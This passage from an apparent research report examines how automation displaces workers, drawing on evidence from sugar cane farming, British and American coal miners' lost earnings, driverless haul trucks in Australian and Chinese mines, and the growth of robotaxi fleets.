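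In January 2025 John Deere announced cameras and software that let its large tractors till a field with nobody on board. A farmer who drives his own tractor would save time with this equipment, much as farmers did when tractors replaced horses, while a sugar mill would save wages. In 2017 São Paulo's sugar and ethanol companies employed 41,500 farm-machine operators and 34,900 lorry drivers, compared with 55,500 unskilled cane workers. Driverless tractors, harvesters and lorries would therefore put more jobs at risk than are left in manual cane work.

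Robots that pick fruit have a harder task than a tractor pulling a plough, because they must find ripe fruit among the leaves and detach it without bruising it. Companies were testing and selling robots for strawberries and apples in 2025, but people still picked nearly all the fruit and vegetables sold fresh in shops. Too few of the robots are in use to have a visible effect on national employment figures. If growers buy many of them, they will probably start where pickers are scarce, as they were in California after 1964.

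## Coal mine closures since 1980 and the miners' later earnings

The Brazilian employment records show whether former cane workers had a formal job eight years later, but not how much each person's pay had changed. Payroll and tax records for coal miners in Britain and the United States do show changes in pay, over periods of eight to fifteen years. Most of these miners lost their jobs because their mine closed or sold less coal, as other fuels became cheaper and, in Britain, the government withdrew its subsidies. Machines were one of several causes, so the records show how displaced miners fared, not the effect of automation alone.

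Losing a job to a mine closure is probably harder on a miner than losing it to a machine. A mine that buys a machine stays open and can move some of its workers to other jobs, but when the whole industry shrinks, nearby mines aren't hiring either. The losses in this section are therefore probably near the upper end of what a miner replaced by a machine would face.

### Why the jobs went

Between 2008 and 2016, American coal output fell from 1,172 million tons to 739 million, and the number of mining jobs fell from 87,000 to 52,000. Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock used monthly data from each state in *The Effects of Fuel Prices, Environmental Regulations, and Other Factors* to estimate how power stations responded to fuel prices and new rules. They attribute 92% of the fall in output to natural gas becoming cheaper relative to coal, and 6% to environmental regulations.

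These percentages refer to tons of coal, but they can be roughly converted to jobs. If output per worker had not changed, mining the 2016 output would have taken about 55,000 people. Lower output therefore accounts for about 32,000 of the 35,000 lost jobs, roughly 30,000 because of gas and 2,000 because of regulation. Higher output per worker accounts for the other 3,000 or so, and these are the only losses that machines could have helped cause. In the 1950s, by contrast, most of the losses came from mines needing fewer workers per ton.

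The conversion assumes that each lost ton eliminated the same number of jobs, which can't be quite right, since some mines need far more workers per ton than others. Coglianese and his co-authors also cite a study of Appalachian mine closures in which falling output per worker mattered even more than gas prices. When machines take over the work, output per worker rises instead.

A Columbia University report, described by Magill (2017) in *Environmental Rules Played Minor Role in Coal's Decline*, attributes about half of the fall in coal use between 2011 and 2016 to cheap gas, 26% to weaker demand for electricity, 18% to renewable energy and 3.5% to regulation. These shares differ from those of Coglianese and colleagues, who explain that the report compared coal output with a 2006 forecast in which electricity demand kept growing, whereas they compared it with actual output in 2008. Both studies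 give gas the largest share and regulation a small one.

For Britain only a looser estimate is possible. By the early 1980s the industry depended on subsidies, which the government began to withdraw after the miners' year-long strike of 1984–85. Over the next ten years British Coal, the state-owned company, lost more than 90% of its jobs and its pits, as Glyn and Machin report in *Colliery Closures and the Decline of the UK Coal Industry* (1997). Glyn wrote in Radical Philosophy (1993) that new investment helped the company double its productivity after the strike. If output had held steady, that doubling would have removed 50 of every 100 jobs. About 90 went, so the other 40 went because Britain dug less coal. But if the fall in output is counted first, productivity explains only about 10 of the 90.

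Machines therefore account for between a ninth and a little over half of the British job losses. The upper figure is probably too high, because closing the worst pits raises average productivity without any new machinery, and Glyn and Machin found that low productivity was the best predictor of closure. But many of the last pits to close had become much more productive beforehand, so a pit could mechanise successfully and still shut. Any productivity gains after 1993 would raise the machines' share.

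Oxera's *King Coal dethroned* lists other reasons for the decline, including gas and nuclear power, worked-out seams, strikes and the closures that followed privatisation. A commentary in Gulf Times links these to the machines, because once coal consumption stopped growing, increased production could no longer offset the jobs lost to rising output per worker.

### British miners after their last mining job

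In *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal*, Rud, Simmons and colleagues (2024) followed 2,152 people who left the coal industry for good between 1979 and 1995, when they were aged 25 to 55. Their data came from a survey of 1% of British employees, which employers had to complete from payroll records. Each employee's National Insurance number stays the same for life, so they could follow people from job to job and town to town.

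The researchers matched each miner with a manual worker in manufacturing, in the same type of occupation and similar in age, sex, county, working hours and past earnings. In the year before the miners left, the two groups earned almost the same, £355 and £353 a week at 2000 prices. The researchers did not require the manufacturing workers to stay employed afterwards, because that would have overstated the miners' losses.

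Miners who found new work earned about 40% less per hour than comparable workers in the first years after losing their jobs, and about 20% less after fifteen years. Their working hours hardly changed. Total earnings, including those of miners without work, were 80% to 90% lower after one year and 20% to 30% lower after fifteen.

To add up losses that stretch over many years, economists calculate a present value. They count a pound lost in the future as less than a pound lost now, because money received now can earn interest. Rud and colleagues used a rate of 5% a year. If *d*₁ is the share of former yearly pay lost in the first year, *d*₂ the share lost in the second, and so on, the total is

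*d*₁ + *d*₂/1.05 + *d*₃/1.05² + … + *d*₁₅/1.05¹⁴

A miner who earned £20,000 a year and lost 90% of it in the first year, 60% in the second, 40% in the third and nothing after that would lose 1.83 years' pay (0.90 + 0.57 + 0.36), or about £36,700, with later losses discounted at 5% a year. Without discounting, the loss would be £38,000. At the same discount rate, someone who earned nothing for fifteen years would lose 10.9 years' pay.

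| Miners counted | Loss after one year | Loss after fifteen years | Present value of loss, in years of former pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those in work at the time | 40% | 20% | 3.85 |
| Those with some earnings within four years | 80% | 10–20% | 4.02 |
| All, with missing people counted as earning nothing | 90% | 30% | 6.01 |

The two estimates of lost earnings are four and six years' pay, depending on how people missing from the payroll records are counted. Six years' pay was about £100,000 at 2000 prices. Some of the missing people had no job, but the survey also leaves out the self-employed and a few very low-paid workers, so the true loss probably lies between the two estimates. Even when everyone missing is counted as earning nothing, lower wages explain 64% of the loss and lack of work explains 36%.

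These losses are unusually large. Most earlier studies of mass layoffs found that earnings fell by 25% to 50% in the first year. An American study by Davis and von Wachter, which used the same 5% discount rate, estimated the total loss at about 1.7 years' pay over twenty years.

The losses were at least as large when the researchers compared miners only with metalworkers, who also tend to have specialised skills and good wages. The same was true when they counted only underground miners, or only departures that coincided with a mine closure in the county. The last check is useful because the main sample includes everyone who left mining for good, some of whom may have left by choice.

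Earnings also leave out redundancy and early retirement payments. Glyn estimated in Radical Philosophy that about a quarter of the £19 billion the government had transferred to the industry since 1979 went on redundancy, redeployment and early retirement. That is nearly £5 billion, or roughly £24,000 in the prices of the time for each of the 200,000 or so jobs lost. If most of it reached the miners, it replaced a substantial part of their lost earnings, though probably well under half.

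### American coal workers after 2011

American coal employment peaked at about 99,000 in 2011 and fell by more than half over the next decade. Colmer, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Transitional Costs and the Decline of Coal*, used the tax forms that employers file for each worker to trace everyone whose main job had been in coal at any time from 2005 to 2021. They compared 29,500 people who had worked full time in coal every year from 2007 to 2011 with about 123,000 people who had worked full time in those years, nearly all of them outside coal. Everyone in both groups was born between 1955 and 1985. The comparison accounts for age, sex, race, region, previous pay, time with the employer and the employer's size.

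Between 2012 and 2019 the coal workers lost the equivalent of 1.6 years of their earlier pay, or about $147,000 for someone earning the 2011 average of $92,000. They had earnings in 0.37 fewer years than the comparison group and earned 17% less in the years they worked, so lower pay accounts for about three-quarters of the loss. The losses were still growing when the data ended in 2021.

About 38% of the comparison group had a college degree, against 7% of the coal workers, and the main estimate does not adjust for this difference. Some of the earnings gap could therefore come from graduates' pay rising faster. The researchers reached similar conclusions when they compared only people with more and less experience in coal, which makes this problem less serious.

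The American loss averaged 20% of pay a year over eight years, and the British loss averaged 35% to 55% a year over fifteen. Much of the difference arises because the American figure includes people who kept their coal jobs throughout, while the British figure covers only those who left.

Colmer and his co-authors also looked separately at people who left a coal employer. These workers' yearly earnings fell by nearly $20,000 in the first year and were still between about $7,000 and $20,000 lower after five years, depending on the method. Other workers who changed or lost jobs earned $8,500 less at first but had recovered within five years. Many people in both groups left by choice. The losses were larger when the researchers looked only at mass layoffs, in which a firm cut more than 30% of its staff in a year, to isolate people who had been forced out.

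### Whether changing industry or moving helped

Coal workers who left the industry had larger earnings losses than those who stayed. The table shows how much less coal workers earned per year of work than comparison workers in the same position. "Mining" includes oil, gas and quarrying.

| | Stayed in the home area | Moved to another area |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in mining | −13% | −16% |
| Worked in another industry | −30% | −34% |

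About 85% of the total loss arose in years when people still lived in their home area but no longer worked in mining, including years without any work. This doesn't show that moving would have helped, because those who moved and changed industry lost just as much per year worked. The coal workers were also only slightly less likely to move than anyone else.

The people who moved were not a random sample. The table understates what moving could do for an average miner if those with the worst prospects at home were the most likely to go, and overstates it if the most employable were. It does show that moving was not a general remedy, which is less encouraging than the experience of the West Virginians who went to Cleveland when its factories were hiring.

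### Disability benefits and early retirement

Many former miners left the workforce without appearing in the unemployment figures, a pattern researchers call hidden unemployment. Rud and colleagues cite a study of English and Welsh men who were miners in 1981. Ten years later, about 30% had jobs, compared with about 50% on average, and about half described themselves as permanently sick or had retired early.

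Black, Daniel and Sanders (2002), in *The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs*, studied the American coal boom of the 1970s and the bust of the 1980s. When local earnings fell by 10%, payments rose by 3% to 4% for Disability Insurance, which is for people with a work history, and by 4% to 7% for Supplemental Security Income, which is for people with little money. Claims fell when earnings rose.

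This doesn't show that the claimants were fit. Mining injures people, and a miner with a bad back may keep working for a high wage but claim benefits when the best job on offer pays half as much. The study also measured payments across whole areas, so it can't show which claimants had been miners.

Colmer and colleagues could link benefits to individual workers. Between 2012 and 2019, the coal workers received Social Security benefits for 0.37 more years than the comparison group and worked about that many fewer years. Some of this was early retirement, but among people born in 1960 or later, who were too young for a retirement pension, the difference was still 0.20 years. The extra Social Security income on the coal workers' household tax returns came to only 0.08 years' pay, about a twentieth of their total earnings loss.

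### Why miners lose more than other displaced workers

One explanation is that mining paid unusually well for people with little schooling. In 2011 the American coal workers earned about $15,000 a year more than the better-educated comparison group, so almost any other job would have meant a pay cut. This fits German evidence from Haywood, Janser and Koch (2024), who found in *The Welfare Costs of Job Loss and Decarbonization* that unemployment made up only a small part of displaced coal miners' losses, while differences in wages and job security mattered more.

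High pay can't explain all of the British loss, however. Rud and colleagues estimated that people who moved into mining before 1984 gained only 5% to 10% in pay. Losing that gain would have cut wages by at most a tenth, but they fell by 40%. Some of the extra pay made up for danger and discomfort, so a miner who gave it up for safer work lost less in well-being than in earnings.

Another explanation is that miners' skills are of little use elsewhere. Colmer and his co-authors favour it because losses were twice as large outside mining as inside it, and moving away did not reduce them. But losing a high industry wage could produce the same pattern, since a worker who leaves the industry loses that wage wherever he goes. Lost skills also cannot explain why coal workers who stayed in the industry earned 12% to 16% less. The tax forms do not record hours, so those workers may have had less overtime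 rather than lower hourly pay.

If specialised skills were the main reason for the miners' losses, older miners should have lost the most, because they had spent longer acquiring those skills. They did in Britain, but in the United States older workers had smaller total losses than younger ones, even though they were more likely to stop working. British miners' losses were also not clearly different in manufacturing and services, although a miner's skills might be expected to be worth more in a factory.

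The third explanation is isolation. Coal jobs are four times as geographically concentrated as jobs in construction or manufacturing. In the most dependent 1% of American coal counties, more than a third of all jobs were in coal in 2011. *Trapped or Transferred*, a 2026 paper on fossil-fuel workers, adds that a few employers can set pay in such places, which would hold down the wages a displaced miner could get nearby. Isolation would explain why so much of the American earnings loss arose near home, but not why people who moved away did no better.

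British miners who left around the 1984 strike lost more earnings than those who left a few years earlier or later, possibly because the closures put many men with the same background on the job market at once. French's study of farm workers suggests that such crowding lowers pay.

Rud and his co-authors say they cannot identify why miners lost earnings, which matters because the cause affects what kind of help would work. Retraining could restore earnings that miners lost because their skills were too specialised, but it could do less for those who lost the higher pay that came with working in the industry. For that second group, Colmer and his co-authors suggest wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a worse-paid job. They cite research showing that one such American scheme, for workers displaced by foreign trade, got people back to work sooner and raised their long-run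 earnings. Britain retrained people in its former coalfields and supported small businesses and new infrastructure there, but these places remain among the poorest in the country.

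## Driverless haul trucks in mines, 2008–2026

Coal miners lost their jobs while their industry was shrinking, but in the iron ore mines of Western Australia, driverless trucks have replaced drivers while output has risen. There is therefore little doubt that the trucks removed the driving jobs. What became of the drivers is much less clear, because researchers have yet to follow them through payroll or tax records. Most of the evidence comes from company announcements, interviews with staff and censuses of mining towns.

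### How autonomous haulage works

In an open-pit mine, excavators load broken rock into very large trucks, which carry it to a crusher or a waste dump and return empty. Evans explains that haulage was easier to automate than drilling, blasting or repairs because the trucks repeat the same routes in a controlled environment.

An autonomous truck steers by satellite positioning and a digital map of the pit. Central software assigns each truck a destination and controls which one gives way at a junction. Radar and laser sensors detect obstacles, and the truck stops if something is in its path. Other vehicles in the pit carry equipment that reports their positions so the trucks can avoid them. Converting a mine therefore involves equipping its other vehicles as well as its trucks. The iron ore company Fortescue linked its 183 driverless trucks to about 900 excavators, wheel loaders, light vehicles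 and other machines, according to QMEB's *Driverless truck rollout complete at multiple metal mines*.

People still do a good deal of work around the trucks. Controllers monitor the fleet from a console near the mine or in a distant city. When a truck stops for an object, a pit technician checks it and clears the road. Road crews grade the haul roads and remove spilled rock that a driver might have steered around. Mechanics service the trucks, and technicians maintain the sensors and the communications network. Pascoe (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, interviewed 25 employees at one Western Australian mine. They described building virtual models of the mine, clearing objects that the trucks had detected and calling trucks into the loading area. They did much less driving and had learned new computer skills.

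Driverless trucks work longer hours than conventional ones, partly because they don't stop for meal breaks or shift changes. In 2016 each of Rio Tinto's driverless trucks ran about 1,000 hours more than a conventional truck, according to the OECD's *How can automation contribute to energy efficiency and reduced environmental impact* (2018), and loading and hauling cost 15% less. A mine can therefore move the same rock with fewer trucks, which removes some mechanics' work as well as the drivers'.

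### How many trucks there are

Rio Tinto launched its automation programme in 2008 in the Pilbara, the iron ore region of Western Australia. After a two-year trial it announced in 2011 that it would have 150 driverless trucks, or 40% of its fleet, by 2015. It missed that target. By 2017 it had converted only about 20% of almost 400 trucks, but by 2026 the share was over 90%.

Early forecasts also underestimated how many existing mines would convert. Brereton, Franks and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring the social dimensions of autonomous and remote operation mining*, expected the technology to suit new mines because it was difficult to fit to old ones. But the Roy Hill mine in the Pilbara finished converting its 78 existing trucks, made by two manufacturers, in late 2025. By November 2026 the trucks had moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous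 trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). Converting an old mine removes the jobs of current workers, while opening a new mine with driverless trucks only reduces openings for new entrants.

The research company GlobalData keeps the most widely cited count of driverless haul trucks. The table combines figures from S&P Global (2023), the trade publication Mining Technology, and GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026).

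| Date | World | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | nearly 1,600 | – | 975 |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 927 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,024 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | – |

In 2025 Mining Technology reported that the world total of driverless haul trucks would approach 5,000 by the end of 2030. The count passed 5,000 within a year. Nearly all the growth was in China, which now has about two-thirds of the trucks. Outside China the count rose by about 100 between July 2025 and July 2026. The 2026 figure includes autonomous-ready trucks that may still have a driver, so it overstates the number of driverless trucks.

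Chinese sources give higher numbers. *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues) quotes an official of the China National Coal Association, who said that the country's surface coal mines had 88 driverless vehicles in 2020 and over 4,000 five years later. The association had forecast 10,000 by 2026, according to The Express Tribune. GlobalData's count is far lower, although it may miss some trucks. Two Chinese suppliers alone report a total of about 3,400. CiDi had shipped more than 1,900 trucks by August 2026, according to *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026). EACON had installed its system on more than 1,500 battery-electric trucks by October, according to *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar* (Edstrom, 2026). But shipments don't show how many trucks are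 at work today.

China's Baishihu coal mine had 420 driverless trucks in 2025, more than BHP, the largest Australian operator, had across all its mines. The Yimin mine in Inner Mongolia runs 100 electric ones in temperatures as low as −48.5°C, according to Mining Technology. Chen and colleagues link the Chinese programme to safety rules that followed deadly mine accidents and to a government target for "intelligent" coal mines. Almost all the evidence on what happened to drivers comes from Australia, where wages are high and mining companies have long competed for staff, so it may be a poor guide to what happens to drivers in Inner Mongolia.

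### What the companies promised

The OECD reports that converting trucks to driverless operation at two of Rio Tinto's 16 Pilbara mines removed about 200 jobs. The company expected to cut 500 jobs across all 16, or about 4% of its workforce in the region. It promised to offer workers new roles, redeployment and retraining, and in 2017 it committed to doubling the number of people it took on for training. It also pledged A$2 million, or A$4,000 for each of the 500 jobs, for new college courses in robotics and data analysis, which were open to new students as well as existing workers. The OECD does not report how many of the workers in the 200 lost jobs found other work in the company.

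Rio Tinto was also about to build another mine, Koodaideri, which it expected to create 600 jobs, more than the 500 it planned to cut. This scale effect is large, but the figures don't show that the same people would fill the new jobs, and the company intended Koodaideri to be its most automated mine.

Fortescue trained about 200 people as mine controllers and specialists in its driverless truck system, or about one for every four driving jobs. Its 183 trucks would have needed about 730 drivers, at four per truck. Fortescue's chief executive also said that about 3,000 team members "have been trained to work with autonomous haulage", which QMEB presented as thousands of affected workers retrained and redeployed. But most of the 3,000 must have had other jobs, such as operating an excavator, and learned how to work safely near the trucks.

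BHP made the most specific promise. In January 2022 it announced that it would automate all 41 trucks at its new South Flank mine, creating up to 60 roles (Decena 2022), and it expected no job losses. At Newmont's Boddington gold mine, Evans reports, many former truck drivers and drill operators now supervise machines from a control room, but the company acknowledged that some employees chose to leave rather than retrain. Without numbers, we cannot tell whether a handful or a large share of the drivers left. Some may have left because the alternative was unattractive, which companies can easily record as a free choice.

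### The arithmetic for 41 trucks

BHP's promise of 60 new roles is hard to judge without knowing how many drivers South Flank's 41 trucks would need. If the mine works around the clock in two 12-hour shifts and drivers have as many days off as days on, each truck needs four drivers, two working that day and two off. South Flank would then need 164 drivers. Cover for holidays and sickness would raise that number, and time that trucks spend in the workshop would lower it.

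Two published figures for Rio Tinto allow a rough check on the number of drivers per truck. In 2012 the bank UBS estimated that automating half of the company's trucks would cut its workforce by 600 (reported by Brereton and colleagues). The fleet then had about 375 trucks, so the estimate implies 3.2 jobs lost per automated truck. The OECD's figure of 200 lost jobs implies about 2.5 per truck if most of the 80 or so trucks that Rio Tinto had converted by 2017 were at the two mines. Both estimates may already subtract new jobs. If they do, and if Rio Tinto created about as many new jobs per truck as BHP promised (60 for 41 trucks, or nearly 1.5 each), there were about 4.7 drivers per truck on the UBS estimate and 4.0 on the OECD's.

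| Drivers per truck | Driving jobs for 41 trucks | New roles per job removed | Net change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 103 | 0.59 | −43 |
| 3.2 | 131 | 0.46 | −71 |
| 4.0 | 164 | 0.37 | −104 |
| 4.7 | 193 | 0.31 | −133 |

BHP expected to create at most 60 new roles at South Flank, or about three for every eight driving jobs, assuming four drivers per truck. That would be better than in the coal mines of McDowell County, which gained one machine-crew job for every five hand-loading jobs lost, and close to the ratio at the sugar companies of São Paulo, which was about one to three after counting mechanics and lorry drivers. Fortescue's ratio was lower, at 0.27 new roles per driving job, though its count of 200 specialists may leave out some new maintenance jobs.

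BHP could remove 100 jobs at South Flank without dismissing anyone. The mine produced its first ore in May 2021, a year before the driverless trucks were due to start, so BHP could plan its hiring around them and move drivers to neighbouring pits that still used drivers. Rauso reports in *BHP to sack workers at massive Mining Area C mine* that South Flank's trucks were fully driverless by June 2023. Most of the loss there fell on new entrants, who would otherwise have had about 100 more driving jobs to apply for.

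On the same assumption, the 5,684 trucks in GlobalData's count would replace about 23,000 driving jobs worldwide if they all ran without drivers around the clock, before counting new roles. The true figure is lower, because some of the trucks still have drivers and others went to new mines that never employed any. Earlier forecasts were much higher. *Indigenous Employment Futures in an Automated Mining Industry* (Holcombe and Kemp, 2018) cites a consultancy's prediction that robots would replace more than half of all miners by 2020. It also cites a World Economic Forum estimate that digital technology of all kinds could remove about 330,000 mining jobs within a decade, nearly 5% of the industry's global workforce. The first forecast was wrong, and driverless trucks alone have removed far fewer than 330,000 jobs.

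### Who got the new roles

There are two figures on how many control staff came from mine jobs, both for BHP. *Autonomous mining transforming the labour force* (Haslam McKenzie, 2023) reports the company's claim that more than half of the control team at its Jimblebar iron ore mine had been heavy-vehicle operators. But it also reports research by Cooney and Lansbury, who found that fewer than 10% of the staff at BHP's remote operations centre in Brisbane had transferred from the coalfield mines it supervises.

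The difference may come partly from who was counted. Jimblebar's figure covers the control team of one mine, while a remote operations centre also employs planners, schedulers and technical staff, few of whom are likely to have driven trucks. Distance probably matters too. The Brisbane centre is 800 kilometres from the mines, so a driver who lived in a coalfield town would have had to move to work there. Many Pilbara workers fly to the mines from Perth, where the iron ore companies have their control rooms, and could take a control room job without moving.

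Even the Jimblebar figure doesn't show that most drivers became controllers. If former drivers had filled half of the 60 new roles at South Flank, only 30 of the 164 drivers who needed a job would have moved into the new work. The other 134 would have had to find something else, at BHP or elsewhere.

Pascoe's interviews have a similar limitation. They describe well how work changed for people who were still at the mine, but they missed anyone who had left or failed to get a new role. The parish records of English threshers likewise omitted people who had moved away.

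### Skills, pay and place of work

Brereton and colleagues expected the new roles to require mathematics, science and an aptitude for information technology. They thought moving existing operators into these roles would not be easy, because car manufacturers had spent heavily on retraining workers for automated factories but had struggled to keep them.

People who work in the industry are more confident. In Evans's article, the head of autonomous-haulage training at Epiroc, which supplied Roy Hill's system, says the biggest gap is in mindset and decision-making rather than technical ability. The company trains workers through classes, simulators and supervised practice. Epiroc has an interest in presenting the change as manageable, but the claim is plausible for controllers, because drivers already know how traffic moves through a pit and what a dangerous road looks like. That knowledge is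 less useful for repairing sensors or analysing data, and those jobs are more likely to go to people with a trade or a degree.

The drivers' experience may also be hard to replace. Sharon Parker, who studies technology and work at the Future of Work Institute, told Evans that people who supervise automated systems can become complacent and fail to notice when something goes wrong. She compared them to pilots who lose the habit of flying. Airlines require pilots to keep practising, but if a mine has no crewed trucks, its future controllers may never have driven one.

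There is little evidence on pay. Brereton and colleagues thought that operators' salaries might fall, since a control room is safer than a pit and does not require workers to live far from home. Others in Evans's article describe the new roles as more valuable, without saying what they pay. Pay matters because former coal miners in Britain and the United States lost more from lower pay in their next jobs than from time out of work. A driver who moves to a worse-paid job at the same mine counts as successfully redeployed, but could lose a lot of money.

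Work has moved from the mines to operations centres in the city. By 2012 Rio Tinto had about 450 people in its Perth centre and BHP had about 340 in its own. Not all of these roles were new, because some staff had done the same planning work at the mines. The change clearly benefits people who want to live in a city, and Brereton and colleagues thought it might bring more women and older people into mining.

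Modelling for the 2013 study estimated that driverless trucks at a typical iron ore mine could eliminate 113 to 226 jobs in one Pilbara town and 68 to 136 in another, depending on how far the company automated and whether it put the control centre in Perth or in the region. Companies can choose to put the centre near their mines. The gold company Newcrest planned its control centre for Orange, a New South Wales town 25 kilometres from its Cadia Valley mines, with room for up to 300 people to work or train.

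### Indigenous workers

Indigenous Australians are more exposed to driverless trucks than most mining workers. Holcombe and Kemp report from census data that 55% of Indigenous people in mining were machinery operators and drivers, 24% were technicians and trades workers, and only 5% were professionals. By 2016, mining had become the largest employer of Indigenous men in remote areas, with 4,275 of them, or 18% of those in work.

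If the 55% share also holds for Indigenous men in remote Australia, about 2,350 of them operate or drive machines in mines. That is about one in ten Indigenous men there who have a job. Not all of them drive haul trucks, and many work at mines that have not automated. But there are few other jobs nearby. Only 36% of working-age Indigenous people in remote and very remote areas had a job, and miners' wages often support relatives without jobs.

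The new roles are hard for these workers to get. Many are in Perth or Brisbane, and most require more schooling than remote communities have been able to provide. Training schemes have mainly prepared people for the jobs that are disappearing. Holcombe and Kemp describe a BHP traineeship that combined technical training with lessons on money, health and working away from home, and led to a basic certificate in surface mining. They ask whether companies will keep offering such schemes when the jobs they lead to no longer exist.

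Many Indigenous groups have agreements with mining companies that promise jobs and training in return for the use of their land. According to Holcombe and Kemp, few of these agreements account for the possibility that technology will reduce the number of local jobs. A company could therefore keep its promise to train local people and still employ fewer of them each year.

The record before automation was encouraging, as the number of Indigenous employees held steady during the last mining slowdown while the number of other employees fell. Whether that will continue is uncertain. Census figures don't separate local workers from Indigenous people who fly in from cities, so researchers could miss a sharp fall in one community if hiring elsewhere made up for it.

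### Whether growth absorbed the loss

Haslam McKenzie, a professor at the University of Western Australia, argues that automation has had a negligible overall effect on mining jobs. She draws on a 2023 article by Storey. In their account, automation made particular roles obsolete, but companies usually moved the workers to other jobs because mines were expanding, could not find enough staff, and wanted to keep drivers who already had site training. As evidence, she points to the unions, which worried about job losses at first but responded mildly, and to the 2021 census, which showed little change in the workforce and population of mining communities.

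Output growth could make up for lost driving jobs more easily across a whole mining company than at a single mine. People in the industry told Brereton and colleagues that a fully driverless fleet would cut the workforce of a typical iron ore mine by 30% to 40%. That mine's output would then have to rise by 43% to 67% to keep employment level. But a mining company also employs people on railways, at ports, in processing plants and in offices, and driverless trucks do not affect most of them. Rio Tinto's 500 job cuts were about 4% of its Pilbara workforce, which implies a total of about 12,500. Based on the South Flank figures, automating 400 trucks would remove about 1,600 driving jobs and create about 600 new roles. Output growth of about 9% would offset the net loss of 1,000 jobs, or 8% of the workforce, if employment grew in proportion to output.

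Output did grow on that scale. In 2008 Rio Tinto planned to raise its Pilbara output to as much as 320 million tonnes a year, and it now produces about 366 million. So Haslam McKenzie is probably right that total employment held up during the expansion. In American coal mines after 1947, by contrast, output was flat and nearly all labour savings led to job losses.

Her evidence on the workers themselves is weaker. Many drivers live in Perth and fly in, as she notes, so the census of mining towns could hardly have detected their job losses. The census also predates the conversions at South Flank and Roy Hill. The unions' mild response is not strong evidence either, because displaced workers often have little voice, as in California's tomato fields.

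A general staff shortage also does not guarantee every driver a job. Evans reports that enrolment in Australian mining engineering courses has fallen by more than 60% in ten years, but a truck driver cannot fill an engineer's vacancy without years of study. BHP spent about A$300 million on its FutureFit Academy, which offers paid training to people with no mining experience and was meant to widen the pool of recruits as much as to retrain existing staff. In 2026 BHP cut the jobs of up to two dozen of the academy's trainers, supervisors and office staff.

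### The redundancies of 2026

In August 2026 BHP told workers at Mining Area C, next to South Flank, that it would make some of them redundant as it extended driverless trucks to the mine's last pit. Industry sources told Rauso that up to about 10% of the 1,596 staff, or roughly 160 people, could lose their jobs. That figure includes any workers BHP might move elsewhere. The company said it would give priority to finding them new roles. It had just reported record iron ore output of 265 million tonnes and earnings of US$14.5 billion.

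These redundancies are the clearest sign so far that growth does not always protect drivers. While BHP was converting its mines one at a time, it could send drivers to pits that still needed them, but each conversion left fewer of those pits. This may explain why the company expected no job losses at South Flank in 2022 but announced redundancies at a neighbouring mine four years later. Even if BHP redeployed nobody, it would lose only about 1% of its iron ore workforce in the region.

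In October BHP announced about 300 more job cuts at South Flank, Mining Area C, Newman and Jimblebar. It blamed a 14% fall in iron ore prices since January and higher fuel and shipping costs, according to Miningmx's *BHP to cut 300 iron ore jobs in Australia as costs mount* (2026). The World Socialist Web Site's *BHP to cut 300 Pilbara iron ore jobs* (2026), which opposes the cuts, says it is unclear whether the 300 include about 150 cuts at Mining Area C. The total is therefore between 300 and 450, and driverless trucks may account for a third to half of it. BHP expected to raise output by another 12.5% over the same financial year, so it evidently thought it could mine more ore with fewer people.

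The unions were less relaxed than Haslam McKenzie had found them in 2023. An alliance of two mining unions sought talks with BHP to limit forced redundancies, and the electrical workers' union demanded proof that each redundancy was necessary. The state government said its job centres would help.

Drivers who lose their jobs are better placed to find other work than the coal miners of McDowell County, where mining had been almost the only employer. Many live in or near a large city, and Australia's unemployment rate was 4.7% in September 2026, though that was the highest in nearly five years. But a driver who earned a high wage for work that required little schooling may find, as many coal miners did, that other jobs pay much less.

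National forecasts are milder than the cuts at a single mine. Brereton and colleagues expected automation to slow the growth of mining jobs without reducing their number, relying partly on boom-year projections that Australia would need over 21,000 more machinery operators and drivers between 2008 and 2015. More recently, the Mining and Automotive Skills Alliance projected that the number of truck drivers will fall by more than 10% by 2028, Evans reports. A decline of that size could come from retirements and ordinary departures, without dismissals. Drivers at a mine that converts its whole fleet have less time to adjust, because nearly all their jobs disappear within a year or two.

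## Driverless trucks and taxis set against the mining and farming record

Driverless vehicles reached public roads later than mines. In a mine, other machines transmit their positions to a driverless truck, but pedestrians, cyclists and ordinary drivers on public roads do not. By late 2026 driverless taxis had become a real business in some large cities, while driverless trucks still ran on only a handful of routes.

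### Where the vehicles run

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest American operator of driverless taxis, or robotaxis. In June 2026 it had 3,500 cars and was selling more than 500,000 trips a week, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). By October it had about 4,000 cars. It hopes to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, using part of the $5 billion it has just borrowed (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

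Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates from September, when the service covered 13 metropolitan areas. The table shows the eight largest.

| Metropolitan area | Cars | Service area (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 |
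| Austin | over 300 | over 390 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 155 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 |

San Francisco and Los Angeles have about half of the cars. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, but that its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

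Driverless taxis operate commercially in more than 20 cities worldwide, according to the IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). Three of the five leading companies are Chinese, including Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu.

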